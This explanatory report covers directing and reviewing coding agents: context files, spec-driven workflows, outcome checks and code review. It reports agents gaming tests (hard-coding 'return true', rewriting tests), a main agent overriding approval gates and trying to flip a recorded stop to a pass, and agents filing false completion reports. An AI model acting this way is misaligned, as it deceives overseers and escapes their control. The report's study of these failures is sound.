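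exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, has published one employee's three-line CLAUDE.md to show how short such a file can be. The post recommends deleting most system prompts, skills and AGENTS.md files. Yet one line of the CLAUDE.md forbids the agent from ever pushing code to a remote repository, and another requires it to run a particular formatting command after every edit. The third tells it to convey intent to other agents instead of giving them orders, which is close to commander's intent. Anthropic likewise recommends telling Fable 5 the reason for a request.

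The evidence for stating constraints is stronger than the evidence for leaving out steps. Controlled experiments show that agents violate requirements they don't know about. None of the studies above compared outcome briefs with prescriptive briefs on the same task, so the case against dictating the method rests mostly on the companies' experience and OpenAI's internal figures. A developer who is unsure about a constraint should therefore keep it, and one who is unsure about a step can try removing it.

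OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. Khatri estimates that detecting even a 10-point change takes at least 120 test tasks, and few teams have that many. A team that tries a shorter file on five tasks will notice if the agent keeps running the wrong build command, but not if it fails slightly more often.

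## Do written specifications and approved plans help?

The companies' advice to shorten instructions mostly concerns text that an agent reads for every task. For a single large feature, many developers instead have the agent write several documents before any code. In this approach, called spec-driven development, the developer and the agent first agree on a specification, or spec, and the agent then implements it. The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. One automatic app generator accounts for 13,749 of those projects, so fewer teams have adopted the practice than the total suggests.

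Most of the developers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said specs made agents more reliable, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from specs and how much from better models. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the full method with a short brief.

### From requirements to code

Two of the best-known tools are Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, and Spec Kit, a set of commands and templates from GitHub that works with about 34 different agents. In Kiro, the developer types a request, and the agent turns it into three documents, pausing for approval after each one. Here is how the login limit might pass through Kiro:

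| Step | What the agent produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | User stories, each with conditions the result must meet | "When an account has had five failed logins within 15 minutes, the system shall refuse every login to it for the next 15 minutes." |
| Design | Components, data, error handling and a testing strategy | Keep the failures and the end time of each lock in the database that all the servers share |
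| Tasks | A checklist in which each item cites the requirements it serves | "Refuse logins during a lock (requirements 1.1 and 1.3)" |
| Implementation | Code, one task at a time | A change to the login function, which the developer can inspect before starting the next task |
| Checks | Tests, optionally derived from the requirements | Spread five wrong passwords over 14 minutes, then confirm that the account is still locked 10 minutes later |

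The "when… shall" wording follows a standard pattern for writing requirements. The conference series AI Engineer describes this pattern in its account of a 2025 talk on Kiro.

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes a similar sequence in Spec Kit. The developer first writes a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change, much like a strict context file. Separate commands then produce the spec, the technical plan and the task list. The developer starts each step and can ask for the finished work to be checked against the documents.

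Developers usually write very little of the specification themselves. Agents drafted the specs for nearly all of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts in student projects that asked an agent to write a specification. The prompts had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec".

Spec-driven development often starts from a short brief, so the agent still has to guess details such as how long a lockout should last. But it writes the guess in a document, where the developer can correct it before any code depends on it. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) makes the same case for specs, and reports that one team writes "must" instead of "should" because agents may treat "should" as optional. A spec helps only if somebody reads and understands it. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing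 Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), which covers a university course, concludes that the method therefore takes more expertise than vibe coding.

### What happens to the spec afterwards

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that people use the same term for three practices. Suppose the company later wants accounts to stay locked for 30 minutes instead of 15. In what Böckeler calls "spec-first" development, the team discarded the spec after building the feature, so the developer writes a new brief or spec for the change. In "spec-anchored" development, the team maintains the spec, so the developer edits it and has the agent update the code to match. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the spec, and the agent regenerates the code from it.

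Regenerating code is the most ambitious of these and has the least evidence behind it. Böckeler tried an early version of Tessl's tool, which added a do-not-edit comment to the files it generated. The same spec produced different code on different runs, and she had to keep making it more specific to get repeatable results. The approach reminded her of model-driven development, in which engineers described a program in a formal language and generated code from the description. That older method never caught on for business software because it was too rigid. She worries that spec-as-source could be both rigid and unpredictable.

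*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports more success with a 926-word spec for a simple coding agent. Claude Code built the agent from the spec, that agent then built another from the same spec, and both met it. But this was a small program of a kind that models write well, and a billing system with ten years of special cases would need a far longer spec.

Most of the spec tool builders Agarwal and colleagues interviewed kept their specs up to date. Some ordinary users did too, while others discarded their specs or kept each one as a record of a past change without updating it. The tools also differ. Kiro's documentation describes one maintained spec per feature, OpenSpec keeps both maintained specs and an archive of changes, and Spec Kit leaves the choice to the team.

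### What developers write, and how it goes out of date

Agarwal and colleagues studied the interviews alongside 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and the specs from 266 active, popular projects. Their interviewees agreed that a spec should describe what to build. Most of the toolmakers wanted to leave out how to build it and put the design in a separate file. Most of the users included those instructions anyway, particularly for complex tasks or when the agent couldn't work out something such as how an internal system responds to errors. The study used a language model to judge 1,000 specs from the projects. An estimated 77.6% contained implementation detail, and 58.2% had a section or more of it.

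That detail may well help the agent with the task at hand, but it probably makes the spec go out of date sooner. Three-quarters of the specs with implementation detail named things like functions, file paths or library versions, which change whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before. The researchers infer the effect from this. They didn't measure it, and none of their interviewees mentioned it. They suggest maintaining the description of behaviour and treating the implementation sections as notes for a single change.

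Specs also go out of date because developers don't use them for everything. Most interviewees skipped them for small fixes and one-off scripts, and one said there was no time for the process during an emergency repair. An estimated 82% of specs in the projects described new features. A quick fix can therefore change how the login limit works without anyone updating the spec. Agents tend to follow outdated context files over the code, and they might do the same with an outdated spec.

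Participants mostly described checking code against the spec when they finished a change, not later. Nearly all relied mainly on agent-written tests. Those who wanted to catch later mismatches between spec and code built their own checks, such as scheduled agent reviews, but these were costly and not very reliable. One toolmaker's verification command worked about half the time. Such a check can show that the spec has 15 minutes where the code has 30, but not which is wrong, so a person still has to decide.

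Seven interviewees read their specs in full, seven read parts or skimmed, and five left most of the review to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together. If one agent writes the spec, code and tests and nobody reads the spec, a misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests won't catch it.

### Why approving a plan is not approving the result

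An agent can depart from an approved plan, or follow it exactly and produce a poor result because the plan left something out. Böckeler saw a subtler failure with Spec Kit. While researching the code, the agent correctly listed the existing classes. During implementation, it treated that list as classes to build and created them all again. A developer who had approved the research notes would have had no reason to expect duplicates.

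Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people. Ten approved the spec and then let agents implement it with little supervision, relying on tests and reviewer agents. Another seven approved each phase, but sometimes only skimmed the document first.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of a much stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. The user had to approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn. A main agent then gave each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if any file outside those lists had changed. Almost all of these controls were written instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them.

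The logs cover nine features in seven projects, including revisions of two technical books. The agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files, with only one undeclared change left in the project folder. The main agent was less dependable. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, six of them caused by a file-syncing program, but the checks stopped the work only four times. In another case, it recorded a stop and seconds later tried to change the record to a pass, but edited the wrong line.

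The approval step did not always prevent unapproved work. The main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter with openly licensed ones, and the authors replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as a yes and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. A reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and sent them out within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the work.

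Abdo and Brom studied their own workflow, used Claude Code to analyse logs that Claude Code had written, and didn't compare the results with work done without the controls. Their results show how an approval can fail, but not how often this happens elsewhere or whether the rules kept agents within their files. They suggest using ordinary software to run the checks and require approval for added tasks, so that the model can't override these controls. They haven't tested this, but it fits the evidence that agents comply more often when a program enforces a rule.

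The logs also give some reason to review documents that agents draft. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewer agent found faults serious enough to hold up 15 of 20 documents on first reading, including every specification and every task list. Common faults were unproven technical claims and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody confirmed that all of these were real defects.

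### What developers discover only by building

Böckeler mainly complained about the amount of reading. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She tried to build a medium-sized feature with Spec Kit but never finished it. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run the steps and review the files, which repeated each other and the existing code. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote, referring to the text format most specs use.

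She tested the tools in September 2025, and they have changed since. But in a Thoughtworks podcast about eight months later, she still doubted that people were really reading the documents. She also feared a return to waterfall, the older practice of settling all the requirements before building anything. A developer might spend two days perfecting the spec for one feature, then look at the finished page for two seconds and notice something nobody had considered. Her guest Laura Tacho, who works at Amazon's cloud division and has seen teams do well with specs, shared the worry about too much planning and still favours small changes and short feedback loops.

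Supporters of the method reply that developers can still revise the requirements as they learn more. AI Engineer's account of the Kiro talk describes a loop in which the agent's design exposes a side effect, the developer revises the requirements, and the agent produces a new design. This should catch problems that are visible in a written design. It is less likely to help when people don't know what they want until they see the working software.

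Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, suggests some lighter ways to find out what a brief has missed:

- Before working in unfamiliar code, the developer can ask the agent what they are likely to have overlooked.
- The agent can interview the developer one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the architecture.
- For anything visual, it can build a rough page with fake data, or four very different versions, before connecting anything to the real program.
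- It can write a plan that opens with the decisions the developer is most likely to change, and leaves routine work to the end.

A mock-up of the login page might show within minutes that a locked-out customer can't tell when to try again. The developer could then add a general notice about the 15-minute wait, without revealing whether an account exists. None of the three briefs for the login limit mentioned such a notice.

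Shihipar expects surprises even after the plan is approved. When the agent has to depart from the plan, he tells it to choose the cautious option, record the departure in a notes file and carry on. The developer can then see where the plan failed. This is a company's advice about its own model, and it comes without measurements. *SWE-Clar* provides some independent support for the interview, because its agents did much better when they could ask questions before coding.

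Planning matters more when many agents work on the same code. For *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro at Amazon. One engineer on her team may run as many as 50 agents at once. Without planning, she says, an agent produces work that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else". Her engineers spend much of their time deciding how to divide the work and writing down team conventions.

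Kam plans some decisions more carefully than others. Amazon calls a decision that is easy to reverse a "two-way door" and one that is hard to reverse a "one-way door". Her team releases Kiro extensions quickly because they are separate from the core product. It takes more care over how Kiro stores memory, since customers will come to rely on it. Amazon sells Kiro, so Kam has an interest in recommending this way of working, and the interview gives no figures on the results. Few developers run 50 agents, but sorting decisions by how hard they are to undo makes sense with one agent as well. A team can change the length of a lockout in an afternoon, but the format of a public interface is harder to change because other companies may build on it.

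### How the method compares with a short brief

Claims about token use also conflict. GeekWire reports that Swami Sivasubramanian, an Amazon vice president, says Kiro's upfront specs use tokens more efficiently by avoiding aimless back-and-forth. One team on Reddit that had compared the two approaches reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, the opposite of the result in Agarwal and colleagues' sample. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." An executive's sales claim and an anonymous post are both weak evidence, and any savings may depend on how much rework a spec prevents.

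Onagh and Nayebi's experiment is probably the best evidence for writing things down first, because their detailed template reduced failures. But the exercises were an hour long and used a single form, with no approved design or task list.

*Spec Kit Agents* (2026) came closer to testing the full method. It compared agents that went through all of Spec Kit's steps with agents that began coding immediately. But the experiment approved every plan automatically, so it couldn't test the benefit of a person reading one. The agents using Spec Kit also had 90 minutes while the others had 40, and a language model scored the quality of the work.

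Other experiments test the effect of planning alone. In *DCAS* (2026), a small open model fixed 42.8% of a set of real bugs without a separate planning step and 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan. A plan from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its score by about 15 points, though some of that gain presumably came from the stronger model solving the hard parts of the problem. In *SlopCodeBench*, however, an instruction to plan first slightly lowered the strictest measure of success. Planning may help weaker models more, but the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this.

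InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports that giving reviewers a specification took extra time and made them more confident but no better at finding bugs. Writing the spec first and then generating the code from it in a fresh step did change the outcome. If that holds elsewhere, a spec is more useful for guiding the work than for inspecting it afterwards.

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that would help explain any benefit from written specs. Some developers would write a spec and give it to the agent, some would write one and keep it from the agent, and the rest would write none. If the withheld specs helped almost as much as the shared ones, the benefit would come mainly from developers working out what they want. They could then get most of that benefit from a short interview with the agent and half a page of acceptance criteria, with far less to read and keep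 up to date.

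## When is it enough to judge the result instead of the code?

After approving a plan, the developer still has to check what the agent built by reading the code, trying out the program, or both. Few developers have time to read all the code that agents write, so it matters whether trying out the program is sometimes enough.

Decades ago, management researchers asked a similar question about people. A manager can watch how employees work or only measure what they produce.

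### Watching the work or measuring the output

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) starts with a puzzling difference between two departments in the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department needed only 22 employees to buy about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored the items employed about 1,400 people, including some 150 managers. Purchasing officers asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered how reliable each had been, and chose one. They didn't need to know how the manufacturer made the part. Warehouse foremen had to watch people pick and pack orders, question them about their methods, and check each worker's output at the end of the day.

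Ouchi argues that a manager can monitor only two things, the work and its result. Which one to monitor depends on whether the manager understands how the work leads to the result and whether the result can be measured.

| | Manager understands the process | Manager doesn't understand the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is measurable** | Monitor either one (the Apollo Moon program) | Measure the output (a fashion boutique) |
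| **Result is hard to measure** | Watch the work (a tin-can factory) | Neither works (a research laboratory) |

If every worker and machine in the tin-can factory follows the right steps, the cans will come out right, so nobody needs to inspect them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and markdowns on leftover stock. The Apollo program could have either monitored the steps or measured the result. Ouchi says organizations in that position normally choose the cheaper method, but Apollo couldn't risk a single failure, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. A research laboratory can't use either method, because no set of steps reliably leads to a discovery, and a discovery may take decades to prove its worth. The laboratory has to choose its scientists carefully and rely on the values they learned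 in training.

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested similar ideas by studying how 54 shops in a Californian shopping center paid their sales staff. A salary rewards behavior, while a commission rewards results. Shops whose staff gave customers a lot of individual help, which is hard to reduce to rules, were more likely to pay commission. Shops where managers could easily watch the staff tended to pay salaries, as did small chains, for which commissions were expensive to administer. Together with a measure of business risk, these factors correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops, compared with 33 for guessing "salary" every time.

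Eisenhardt also considered a cost that Ouchi had left out. Salespeople on commission can lose income through no fault of their own, and employers usually have to pay them extra for bearing that risk. If workers don't mind risk, the choice depends only on whether behavior or results are cheaper to measure. The same is true for a developer using a coding agent, because the agent has no income to lose and the developer and the users bear all the risk.

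Three of the developers that Huang and colleagues observed were working in unfamiliar fields and judged the agent mostly by how the program behaved. Their position was much like the boutique owner's, and their approach was reasonable as long as they could recognize a good result. Someone who knows nothing about security can't assess the code for a login limit or tell whether an attack would succeed. That situation is closer to Ouchi's research laboratory, and it is probably sensible to ask a colleague who knows the field.

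Software doesn't fit Ouchi's table neatly, because code can count as either process or output. For a customer, the output is a login page that works, and the code is part of how it works. For the engineers who will have to change the page next year, the code is the output. A developer can measure much of what the customer cares about by running the program, but it is harder to measure whether a function fits the rest of the system or will make sense to the next engineer. Security is somewhere in between, because a test can confirm that one known attack fails but can't rule out all the others.

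### What happens to the part nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach what was on the test.

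A simplified version of the model, with two tasks, shows why the opponents might be right. A teacher puts effort *t*₁ into tested skills and *t*₂ into everything else. The school pays *a*₁ and *a*₂ for each unit of effort, and the personal cost of the work, *C*, depends only on the total. The teacher chooses the two efforts to maximize

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If the school can't measure the second kind of work, it can't pay for it, so *a*₂ is zero. An hour spent encouraging curiosity is as tiring as an hour of test preparation but earns the teacher nothing. A teacher who cared only about pay would spend no time on it, and raising *a*₁ would not help. Real teachers care about more than pay, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model also predicts that rewarding one task draws attention away from others. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker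 the incentives should be for the parts that compete with it, and that sometimes a fixed wage is best.

The model doesn't apply literally to an agent, which earns nothing and doesn't get tired. But AI companies often train coding models by rewarding code that passes tests, and developers often tell agents to keep going until the tests pass. Both practices push the agent to do the measurable part of the job, but not to keep the code readable.

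Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are easier to apply to agents than a fixed wage. One is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have one agent make the tests pass and another look only for duplicated code and unnecessary changes. The other is to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to assess. Banning an agent from editing the existing tests would be a useful restriction.

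### What each kind of check misses

The most direct way to judge a result is to run the feature. A developer can open the login page, type five wrong passwords and see what happens on the sixth attempt. They may also notice something the brief didn't mention, such as a confusing error message. But they see only the cases they try, and they are unlikely to spread the attempts across several servers or wait 15 minutes to see whether the lock lifts. They would also have to repeat the checks after every change.

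Automated tests make it easy to repeat checks. When the developer writes the tests, they check for what the developer wanted, even if the agent understood something different. But they also miss whatever the developer overlooked, as happened in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment.

An agent can also pass narrow tests without doing the task. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes this happening at StrongDM, which makes security software for managing access to other systems. Soon after the team added tests, its agent began taking shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function return "true" for every input. A permission check written that way would pass any test that tried only permitted users. McCarthy also warns that an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match faulty code. He doesn't say how often either happened, and the team started in July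 2025 with models that are now old.

The prescriptive brief for the login limit asked for a test that makes six wrong attempts in a row and checks that the last one returns a 429. An agent could pass that test with one counter for the whole website, which would lock out every customer after any five wrong passwords. The agent might have been looking for the easiest way to pass, or it might have misunderstood the brief, but the test result would be the same.

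If the agent treats the limit as applying to the whole website and also writes the tests, it will write a test that passes when the limit is site-wide. Agents can also write tests that check nothing useful.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a simple way to catch some weak tests. They run the agent's new tests on the original code, where the tests should fail. If a test passes before the bug is fixed, it can't show that the fix worked. Any team could adopt this check, but it works best for bug fixes. Even a poor test for a new feature will usually fail on the old code, because the feature doesn't exist yet.

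Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the checks, but they can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that the tests in a pull request are often too strict for judging other solutions, because someone wrote them to check one particular change. For example, a hidden test for the login limit might require a 429 even though the outcome brief never mentioned status codes. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues sometimes have a language model adapt the tests to the names and wording in each solution.

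A hidden test may not stay secret. If the agent sees the result after every attempt, it can gradually work out what the test requires. On public projects, it may find the finished solution online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that this version of the benchmark scores runs as zero if they are flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

Finally, a developer can compare the new program with one that already does the job. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark in which the agent has to build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. A hidden program gives the old and new versions the same networks, including empty ones and ones with isolated points, and compares the answers. It also checks that the new version is at least 5,000 times as fast. The developer doesn't have to work out the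 right answers in advance, so they can test as many cases as they like.

Judging code by its results probably works best when there is an existing program to compare it with, as when translating a program into another language. But matching results show only that the new program agrees with the old one, including any mistakes. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition found a security vulnerability in one of the original solutions it had planned to use as a reference. Its final reference solutions differed from the original pull request in 80% of tasks.

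### Passing the tests is not the same as being ready to merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three popular Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues. The maintainers weren't told whether a change came from a person or an agent. They decided whether to accept each change and gave their main reason when they didn't.

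Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or ignored conventions. They rejected others because the change didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. The tests had therefore missed faults in the programs' behavior as well as in the quality of the code.

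The agents in METR's study had one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's agents produce acceptable work.

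The more recent FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote its tasks, based on projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, called a blocker.

Lu and colleagues give an example of a blocker that no test of the program's current behavior would catch. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. It used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same message. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line would go there.

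FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026, with larger tasks and more blockers. Some check things that a careful engineer would infer from the request, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. Cognition reports these scores, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
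| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

These figures are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, because those solutions can still lose points for style and other lesser faults. The tasks are also meant to be difficult. The score combines faulty behavior with poor design, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected solutions worked correctly. Still, even the best current models often miss something a maintainer would insist on.

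### StrongDM's software factory

A three-person team at StrongDM has gone further than most in judging only results. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. According to StrongDM's blog, people define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write the code, test it and revise it until it meets the standard.

After the trouble with `return true`, the team started writing what it calls scenarios. Each describes a user's task from start to finish, and the team often stores them outside the codebase. For the login limit, one scenario might follow a customer who forgets her password, gets locked out, waits and tries again. A language model judges how each attempt went. The team estimates what share of attempts would probably satisfy the user, and calls this "satisfaction".

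The product works with services such as Okta, Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often a program can use them. The team therefore had agents build imitations of six of these services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries that programs use to connect to each service.

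Eisenhardt pointed out that organizations can pay for better information about work they can't easily observe. StrongDM has done this on a large scale, although it pays for information about the results instead of about how the agents work. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison says the method would interest him far less at that price, which is about $20,000 a month.

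Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a more basic objection. Tests are useful partly because the tester makes different assumptions from the programmer. If similar models write the code and judge it, both may overlook the same fault, however many scenarios they run. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't solve this, because the judge can still misread the results. Using another company's model as the judge might help, but it could share the same blind spots. Where possible, an ordinary program would be a safer way to check facts, such as whether a user without permission could open a file.

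The article also asks who would be liable if a fault in unreviewed security software harmed a customer. Customers who asked how the vendor built the software would learn that it had exceeded a satisfaction score, but no industry standard defines a passing score. And when the software fails, there may be nobody who understands the code well enough to find out why.

StrongDM could reply that readable code matters less if only agents will ever maintain it. METR notes that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. McCarthy says that errors used to accumulate over long runs of agent work until the product collapsed, and that this changed with a model released in October 2024. If that is right, a team could judge maintainability by whether agents can keep adding features without breaking old ones. But the team would discover a bad design only after building on it.

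McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores, no count of faults found after release and no comparison with reviewed code. It shows that a small team can build working software this way, but not how safe that software is. Security software is also an odd first use of this approach. Ouchi's Apollo example suggests watching the process when a single failure would be very damaging, even if the result is easy to measure. Here the result is also hard to measure, because an access system can work perfectly for every legitimate user and still let an intruder in.

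### Proving that the code works

Willison's own rule is that developers should deliver code they have proven to work. The rule doesn't require them to read every line, and he is particularly interested in how agents could prove that their code works without line-by-line review. But developers need evidence, and an agent's report that all the tests pass is weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests. Willison says that perhaps the most consequential question in software development today is how to prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests.

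For some tasks, a developer can check the result without reading the code. Suppose an agent writes a script to rename 300 photos by date. The developer can run it on a copy of the folder, look through the new names and then delete the script. The result is easy to check, a mistake would do little harm, and nobody will have to maintain the code.

The login limit needs more care. The developer could write tests for the rules in the outcome brief, hide a few of the tests from the agent, and run them all against two servers that share a database. Those tests would cover most of what customers will notice, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had weakened another security check or added a second way to count failures when one already existed. Someone has to look at the diff for that. They can concentrate on which files changed, where the count is stored and what happens before the password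 check, and skim the code that formats the error message.

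## Can one person keep up with reviewing agents' work?

A developer can easily review one diff for a login limit, but struggles to keep up when agents finish four more changes in the meantime. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had the same difficulty with line-by-line review.

### Why an agent's code is harder to review than a colleague's

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how agents affect code review, based on blog articles and Reddit threads that the researchers analyzed with help from language models. Its mechanisms are plausible, even though nobody has tested the theory and people who post about code review may feel more strongly about it than most.

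The main difficulty is the volume of changes. A colleague who takes two days to write a change gives the reviewer two days to catch up, and agents remove that pause. Reviewers respond by skimming, or they spend so much of the week on review that they tire of it and skim anyway.

Agents' code also tends to look tidy whether or not it is right, and programmers say they approve polished code faster because it looks professional. A login function that clears the failure count one line too early reads as smoothly as a correct one.

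A reviewer usually knows what a colleague is good at and can ask why they wrote a change the way they did. With an agent's change, the reviewer often has to work out the intention from the code. The change may also include work nobody requested, as in some of the episodes Tang and colleagues examined. A colleague would probably mention extra work, such as rewriting the password reset page while adding a login limit.

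The developer who wrote the brief at least knows what they wanted, but may still be too confident that the agent delivered it, as people without a template were in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Researchers can use public pull requests on GitHub to measure how often projects accept agents' work. Several studies use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers popular projects, those with at least 500 GitHub stars. After excluding pull requests that only bots had reviewed, it found that the share merged ranged from 54% for Devin to 71% for Codex and Cursor. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), which used a larger sample, reports a similar rate for Devin, 55.5%, but 85.8% for Codex. An agent's acceptance rate seems to depend a good deal on which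 projects are in the sample.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work. The rest had no visible explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which sorted 600 rejections by hand, found that reviewers had abandoned 38%, while problems with the code accounted for 22%.

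Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested a revision or made one. The agents may have got these right the first time, or nobody may have looked closely.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report that projects merge agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. They measured the time from opening to merging, which doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the code. They also report that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable share for human pull requests was 21.5%.

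Studies disagree about some of the basic facts. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' pull requests attract less discussion than people's, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of the five agents drew more comments on average. Studies also disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. A researcher's choice of definition can even reverse a result. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not.

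Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in their own data that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a review but each review is lighter.

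In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how often a merged pull request introduced a fault that a later one fixed. Within 30 days, this happened with 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. In the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Both rates are low, but they leave out bugs that nobody noticed.

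These figures describe public projects, mostly popular ones, and agents that are now old. The agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied date from December 2024 to July 2025, and only 130 of them came from Claude Code. The data also omit bad attempts that developers threw away before opening a pull request. They are therefore a poor guide to how much of a current agent's work deserves to be merged.

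### How far to trust the agent's own account

A developer short of time may read the agent's summary instead of the diff. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from *SWE-chat* sessions against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, whether or not the developer had noticed it.

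Agents often make such claims after doing real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update hadn't changed. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims from cases where an agent admitted an error after being challenged, and 69.3% overstated how far the work had succeeded. Dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time.

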